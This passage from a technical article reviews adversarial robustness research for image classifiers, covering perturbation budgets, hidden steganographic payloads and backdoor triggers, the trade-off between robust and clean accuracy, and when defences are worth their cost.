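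The comparison between architectures is also hard to interpret, because the team set out to test whether perturbations computed for the ViT transfer to CNNs. If the 70.0% and 54.4% figures came from those same perturbations, they show that the noise transferred poorly, not that CNNs resist attacks better. Running AutoAttack on each trained model at a stated budget would settle most of these questions.

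### Larger changes and changes of another shape

A model's protection weakens as the perturbation grows past the training budget. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 at 4/255 and then attacked it with increasing budgets. Its accuracy declined gradually and was close to zero at 16/255.

Perturbations also differ in how concentrated they are. An L2 budget of 2, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, changes every colour value by 1.3 steps, well inside the L-infinity budget of four steps. Concentrated in one 16 by 16 patch, the same budget changes every value there by 18 steps. An L1 budget of 75 lets an attacker switch 75 colour values from one extreme to the other. L-infinity training includes no such concentrated changes, so any resistance to them is a by-product.

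The size of this by-product varies a lot between models. The AdvXL ViT-g/14 was trained only on L-infinity attacks, yet it scored 70.4% at the L2 budget and 46.7% at the L1 budget. In the ViT-S table above, the convolutional stem added four points against L-infinity attacks but nearly 13 against L2 attacks. Two models with similar L-infinity scores can therefore differ in how well they resist other attacks.

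Reznik and colleagues tested robust models without a limit on pixel changes. They searched for image generator inputs that produced pictures two robust classifiers would label differently, each with high confidence. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another model would disagree.

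These figures are less bad than they sound, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person on each picture, so average agreement over all the pairs has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be difficult for robust classifiers, but the result shows that classifiers that are stable around ordinary photographs can make many confident mistakes on other images.

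### Hidden messages and learned triggers

A model that is truly robust on an image at 4/255 will classify it correctly with any message that changes no colour value by more than four steps, even one unlike anything in its training. Some of the hidden signals from earlier sections fit this budget and others don't:

| Hidden signal | Largest change to a colour value | Within 4/255? |
|---|---|---|
| LSB payload | 1 step | Yes |
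| DCT payload, 6.4 bits per block, rounding step of 10 | Up to about 7.5 steps where waves add up | Not always |
| Faint backdoor trigger in 24 patches | 4 steps | Yes |
| Perturbation that hides a photograph and fools CNNs | 10 steps | No |
| Image-specific backdoor trigger | About 83 steps | No |

The DCT figure assumes that about half of the 6.4 bits require a change, so roughly three coefficients per block change by up to 2.5 steps each.

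The LSB payload also fits the other two budgets, with an L2 norm of 0.54 and an L1 norm of about 74. But AutoAttack figures are upper limits on robust accuracy rather than guarantees like those from randomized smoothing, so the model may classify fewer than 71.0% of stego images correctly.

Accuracy on LSB images is probably close to clean accuracy with or without adversarial training, so the defence can recover little lost accuracy. This remains a prediction because none of these experiments on adversarial training used steganographic payloads.

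Corruption training may be the more sensible choice for an operator who knows the hiding method. Fine-tuning on a few thousand stego images would take little compute, and corruption training did not reduce clean accuracy in the blur and noise experiments. But its benefits did not transfer between blur and noise, so training on LSB messages might not help with DCT payloads or learned hiding networks.

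Adversarial training should make it harder to implant a backdoor trigger that fits within the perturbation budget. The linear example of a backdoor used a one-step pattern. Once the model begins to rely on that pattern, PGD with a budget of four steps can erase it from a poisoned photograph and add three steps of its opposite. PGD also adds the pattern to clean photographs of other classes, and training on these teaches the model to ignore it. PGD could remove only four steps of an 83-step trigger, so the model could still learn it.

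This argument holds only if the defender controls the training. Someone who downloads a finished model can only test it, but a robustness test can give some evidence about faint triggers. If a 4/255 trigger makes the model assign 99.9% of images to one class, true robust accuracy at that budget can't be much higher than the share of images that belong to that class. So if a strong attack at that budget leaves half the images correctly classified, that is good evidence that the model has no such trigger, though the test can't rule out a trigger larger than the budget.

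## The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. More precisely, the claim is that for a given perturbation budget, dataset and type of model, training that raises robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy. A robust model can still be more accurate on clean images than an ordinary one. After adversarial training, the largest ViT in the previous section was more accurate on them than the undefended ViT-B/16 in the first section, but it was also far larger and trained on much more data.

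*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) provides a fairer comparison because it trained each network from scratch with the same procedure and changed only the attack's L-infinity budget. The figures below are clean accuracies on ImageNet. WRN-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with layers twice as wide.

| Training budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 |
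| 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 | 75.82 |
| 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 | 74.65 |
| 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 | 72.35 |
| 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 | 68.41 |
| 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 | 60.82 |

Across three CNNs, every increase in the perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy, but larger networks lost less. At 4/255, ResNet-18 lost 17.3 points and WRN-50-2 lost 8.6. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the images themselves or from limited data and imperfect training, and the answer determines whether better methods could remove it.

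### A dataset that forces the trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple dataset in which no classifier can avoid the trade-off. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the rest of the time. Each of the other d features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where

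η = 3/√d

With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and the sign of any one feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging the features leaves the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. This moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

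| The classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. Out of 10,000 attacked examples, 9,500 have a correct strong feature and weak features that point to the wrong label. Out of 10,000 clean examples, 500 have a wrong strong feature and weak features that point to the right label. A classifier can't distinguish these two groups, because the features disagree in the same way in both. If it relies on the strong feature, it gets the 9,500 right and the 500 wrong, and if it relies on the weak features, it does the reverse. So for every 19 attacked examples it gets right by using the strong feature, it gets one clean example wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy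 of at most 19δ, which is 19% for a clean accuracy of 99% and 76% for one of 96%. More data would not change this limit, because the conflict between the features is part of the data distribution.

The conflict depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.01, the mean of the average falls to 0.02, and the average is still right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature is with or without the attack. In this example, the ordinary classifier is more accurate both with and without the attack until the budget reaches about 0.45η.

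### Adjusting the balance with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to a decision boundary for a perturbation within the budget to cause an error. The adversarially trained ViT-B/16 in the previous section had an accuracy of 74.7% on clean images and 49.7% under AutoAttack, so its natural error was 25.3% and its boundary error was at least 25.0%.

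The equation holds for any classifier and doesn't by itself imply a trade-off, since both errors could fall together. It does suggest a way to control the balance. Ordinary adversarial training computes its loss only on attacked images. The team's method, TRADES, minimises a loss with separate terms for the two goals:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the model's output on the clean image x with the true label y. The second penalises the largest difference between the output on x and the output on a perturbed copy x′. The second term doesn't use the label, so it rewards consistent answers even when they are wrong. Raising 1/λ gives this term more weight, which pushes decision boundaries away from the images but makes the model fit the true labels less closely.

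The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with 20-step PGD, so it would probably be lower under AutoAttack. The last column divides the gain in robust accuracy since the previous row by the loss in clean accuracy.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
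| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.7 |

The first gains in robustness lower clean accuracy much less than the last ones do. The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify.

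### Are the classes far enough apart?

In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the same input can belong to either class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't overlap in this way. They measured the L-infinity distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance is 0.212 (54/255), compared with a usual perturbation budget of 8/255. In a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, it is 0.180, compared with a budget of 0.005. They excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images to get some of these results.

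If the classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier must exist. It can measure the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and choose the closest class. A CIFAR-10 cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 54 steps from any image in another class. After a change of up to 8 steps, it is at most 8 steps from the cats and at least 46 from the other classes, so the classifier still chooses cat.

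The proof is correct, but it is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it seems. By L-infinity distance, two CIFAR-10 photographs are at least 54 steps apart if any one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two photographs, including two of the same cat. The measurement therefore shows that photographs are sparsely scattered among all possible images, but it shows little about how easy the classes are to tell apart. The classifier in the proof also requires every member of each class, including photographs that nobody has taken yet. If it had only the training images for comparison, a new photograph of a cat might be closest to a photograph of a dog.

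*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formalizes this objection with a "No Free Robustness" theorem. It describes a family of datasets for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning algorithm always reaches 100% clean accuracy. The paper argues from this family that neither fact guarantees that an algorithm can learn the robust classifier from data.

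The experiments by Yang and colleagues give better reason to blame data and training for the trade-off. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a CNN correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. On clean images, its accuracy was 99.8% in training and 83.5% in testing, while an ordinary network reached 93.8% in testing. The adversarially trained network could therefore be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but not on new ones. This isn't decisive, since a large network can also memorise examples whose features truly conflict.

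The team then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to discourage memorisation. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, the original model can't have already had the best possible trade-off. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the best TRADES model's accuracy by 3.7 points under attack and 0.2 points on clean images, but the model was still about nine points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network. Better training can evidently shrink the trade-off, but none of these methods removed it on CIFAR-10.

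### Two adapters in one vision transformer

An early attempt to control the balance in a ViT builds directly on the idea of strong and weak features. Li and Xu (2023), in *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers*, took a ViT-B/16 with ordinary pretraining, froze its weights and added two small trainable networks, called adapters, to every layer. One adapter learns from clean images and the other from images attacked with FGSM at 1/255. An attention step then decides, for each token, how much of each adapter's output to pass on. Training finishes with a weighted loss:

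λ · L_robust + (1 − λ) · L_clean

Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased accuracy under 5-step PGD at 1/255 from 23.3% to 57.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 80.3%. Using two adapters mattered more than how the team combined them. A single adapter trained with λ at 0.9 reached only 72.3% on clean images and 30.1% under PGD, while an existing method for merging two adapters reached 79.5% and 55.3%. In the example attention maps, the clean adapter attended more to the surroundings and the robust adapter more to the object.

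Versions of the model that were more robust to attacks were less robust to other difficulties. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that models find hard, accuracy fell from about 47% to 22% as λ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. An error score for visible damage such as noise, blur and compression rose from 31.7 to 41.6. A hidden message that wasn't optimized to fool the model resembles random noise more than it resembles a PGD perturbation, so the most attack-resistant version might not handle such messages best.

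These figures need some caution because five steps of PGD are a weak test and the paper has no AutoAttack results. It also has no version with λ at zero, so the full loss of clean accuracy relative to a model trained only on clean images is unknown. For smaller models, Li and Xu report drops in clean accuracy of 4.6 points for ViT-Ti/16 and 5.0 for ViT-S/16 over the same range of λ. But their ViT-Ti/16 starts at 82.1%, almost ten points above the one that Govindarajan and colleagues tested. Different pretraining and the extra adapter weights may explain part of that gap, but it is surprisingly large for such a small model.

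### A proof with no trade-off

Whether a ViT must lose clean accuracy to become robust depends on its training data. In a 2026 paper, Zhang, Ding and colleagues describe data for which it doesn't have to. They prove that a ViT adversarially trained on such data can show benign overfitting, which means that it fits the training data almost perfectly, noise included, and still does well on new data.

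In the model, each image has M patches. One patch contains a fixed signal, μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. The other patches contain random noise with no component along either signal. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, without the residual connections, normalisation or separate MLP blocks of a real ViT. The attacker can change each patch by an L2 distance of up to τ.

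The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where d is the number of values in a patch and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The proof also requires d to be far larger than the square of the number of training images, N, and it assumes a fixed number of patches, small initial weights and a small learning rate. There are three cases:

| Attack budget τ | Requirement on the data | Outcome |
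|---|---|---|
| Below roughly ‖μ‖ divided by a logarithm of the attention width | N · SNR² above a constant | Attention learns to find the signal, much as in ordinary training |
| Above that, up to a constant times ‖μ‖ | N · SNR² much larger | Attention stays nearly uniform, the model becomes linear, and training takes M times as long |
| ‖μ‖ or more | None | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

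In the first two cases, the clean error is at most exp(−C · d · SNR²) and the robust error at most

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is an unspecified constant. Suppose C · d · SNR² is 10. The bound on the clean error is then 0.005%. With a budget of a tenth of ‖μ‖, the bound on the robust error is 0.03%, and with half of ‖μ‖ it is 8.2%. If the signal is strong enough, both errors can be close to zero, so robustness costs almost nothing.

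This result doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because it assumes different data. Here the signal is always correct, and there is no large group of weak features for the classifier to rely on. The result therefore supports the view that the trade-off comes from the data, and it applies to photographs only to the extent that they resemble the data assumed here.

The limit on the budget is also stricter than the third case suggests. The point halfway between two signals at right angles is 0.71 · ‖μ‖ from each. With that budget, an attacker can turn an image of either class into the same picture. Any classifier must then be wrong for one of them, so the robust error is at least 50%. The formula for the robust error can't hold for larger budgets. The theorem allows for this only because its upper limit on τ includes an unspecified constant.

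Zhang, Ding and colleagues found the predicted pattern in synthetic data and in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added noise, including in tests with a realistic ViT. They advise keeping τ small relative to the signal length ‖μ‖, but this is hard to do because nobody knows ‖μ‖ for a class of real photographs.

### Easing the attack on difficult images

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of adversarial training that contribute little to robustness. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then identified the images that it classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of that budget could make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the training perturbations on these boundary images had almost no effect on final robustness, and an appropriately weak perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening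 the perturbations on the other images reduced robustness sharply.

RAAT therefore uses a smaller budget for boundary images. It also attacks two altered versions of the same photograph and blends the results. It then penalizes the model if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked versions. This penalty encourages the output to change gradually as the image changes, instead of staying fixed and then jumping.

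The figures below compare RAAT with ordinary adversarial training, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, RAAT | AutoAttack, ordinary | AutoAttack, RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 | 83.69 | 46.74 | 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 | 87.54 | 50.96 | 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 | 58.53 | 25.02 | 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 | 59.89 | 27.27 | 27.81 |
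| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 | 46.77 | 17.07 | 17.88 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in every row, and clean accuracy rose or barely changed, so RAAT did more than exchange clean accuracy for robustness. The improvement is small, however. Cons-AT, the best earlier method in the same tests, scored 83.42% on clean images and 47.72% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and RAAT's lead over it is about the size of the variation between runs. A version of RAAT added to a stronger training procedure reached 82.76% on clean images and 51.65% under AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18. Its clean accuracy is about 11 percentage points below that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained, though the networks differ.

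Wang and colleagues tested only CNNs. A ViT might respond differently, because its adversarial training depends heavily on pretraining and gradient clipping.

### The price of protection against hidden data

Standard attacks use budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, but an LSB payload changes no colour value by more than 1/255. In the table at the start of this section, training at 1/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by 6.3 points for ResNet-18, 3.8 for ResNet-50 and 2.3 for WRN-50-2. These losses are less than 40% of those at 4/255, but they aren't negligible. For ViT-B/16, the adapter results suggest a loss of at least 0.4 to 3.8 points, depending on how much robustness the operator wants. There is no matched comparison between an ordinary ViT and one trained only at 1/255.

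A budget of 1/255 covers even the worst-case change of that size, and a typical message is far from the worst case. In a linear model, the LSB payload in the earlier example typically shifts the output only as much as a worst-case perturbation with an L2 size of 0.54/388, or about 0.0014. For a payload at 40 dB, the equivalent size is about 0.01.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* includes clean accuracies for L2 budgets this small:

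| L2 training budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 |

Training with a budget of up to 0.05 changed clean accuracy by less than 0.7 points, and WRN-50-2 even improved slightly. By the linear estimate, a budget of 0.05 would leave a wide margin over a typical LSB payload and a fivefold margin over a typical payload at 40 dB. Protecting against ordinary messages might therefore barely reduce clean accuracy, while protecting against every message of the same size would reduce it by several points. The estimate is rough because real networks aren't linear, and it doesn't apply to a learned hiding method whose changes line up with the classifier's features. If it is right, an undefended model already resists most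 ordinary payloads, so training with this small budget would add little protection.

Lower accuracy on ImageNet doesn't always mean lower accuracy on the task the operator cares about. When the same researchers fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the version trained at 4/255 reached 97.92%, compared with 97.14% for the ordinary version, although it had been almost 12 points worse on ImageNet. When they froze the network and trained only a new final layer, the version trained at 4/255 reached 93.35% and the ordinary version 78.16%. These are clean accuracies, so they don't measure how much robustness remained after fine-tuning.

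### When the protection pays for itself

Let q be the share of incoming images that carry a perturbation. A model's overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) · (clean accuracy) + q · (accuracy on perturbed images)

Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by ΔC points and raises accuracy on perturbed images by ΔP points. It improves overall accuracy when

q > ΔC / (ΔC + ΔP)

Li and Xu's adapter results illustrate this trade-off. The last column shows the proportions of attacked images at which each of the five settings has the highest overall accuracy.

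| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Best when attacked images make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.10 | 23.26 | Less than 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 84.03 | 33.84 | 0.7% to 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 83.66 | 37.99 | 8.2% to 14.5% |
| 0.7 | 81.11 | 50.99 | Never |
| 0.9 | 80.34 | 57.50 | More than 14.5% |

The 0.7% threshold is imprecise because it rests on a difference of only 0.07 points in clean accuracy. But an operator who expects one attacked image in 50 should still choose a mild defence, and the strongest one makes sense only if attacks are very common. Yang and colleagues make the same point with the example of a self-driving car. Nearly all the street signs it passes are regular ones, so if robustness lowers accuracy on those, the car's designer may be tempted to do without it.

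If a mistake on an attacked image does k times as much harm as one on a clean image, the threshold becomes ΔC / (ΔC + k · ΔP). With k = 100, moving λ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces expected harm once more than about one image in 900 is an attack. An average loss of two points in clean accuracy might be acceptable if it affects all classes equally, but not if most of it falls on a rare disease.

The calculation treats q as fixed, but attackers respond to the model. They may attack a weak model more often and give up on a strong one, which favours the defence. However, they may also keep trying. If a model resists 57.5% of attacks, and each attempt uses a different image with the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker needs only one success, for example to get one banned picture past a filter, the gain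 in robust accuracy is worth much less than the formula suggests.

For hidden messages, the possible benefit has a ceiling. Let D be the number of points that an undefended model loses on images with a payload. At best, a defence makes the payload harmless, so that the defended model does as well on stego images as on clean ones. Its gain on stego images is then D − ΔC, and the break-even share becomes

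q = ΔC / D

In the test by Shukri and colleagues, hidden messages lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by two points (D). A defence that lowers clean accuracy by two points, about as much as ART did for ViT-S on CIFAR-10, could not improve overall accuracy even if every image carried a message. One that lowers it by 0.2 points would improve overall accuracy if more than 10% of images carried messages. ResNet-50 lost seven points in the same test. Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, so it would help ResNet-50 overall only if more than half of all images carried messages. Training with an L2 budget of 0.05 lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, which reduces the required share to about 3%. These shares combine results from different datasets and assume that the defence removes the whole loss caused by messages. A real defence would probably recover only part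 of that loss, so the shares are minimums.
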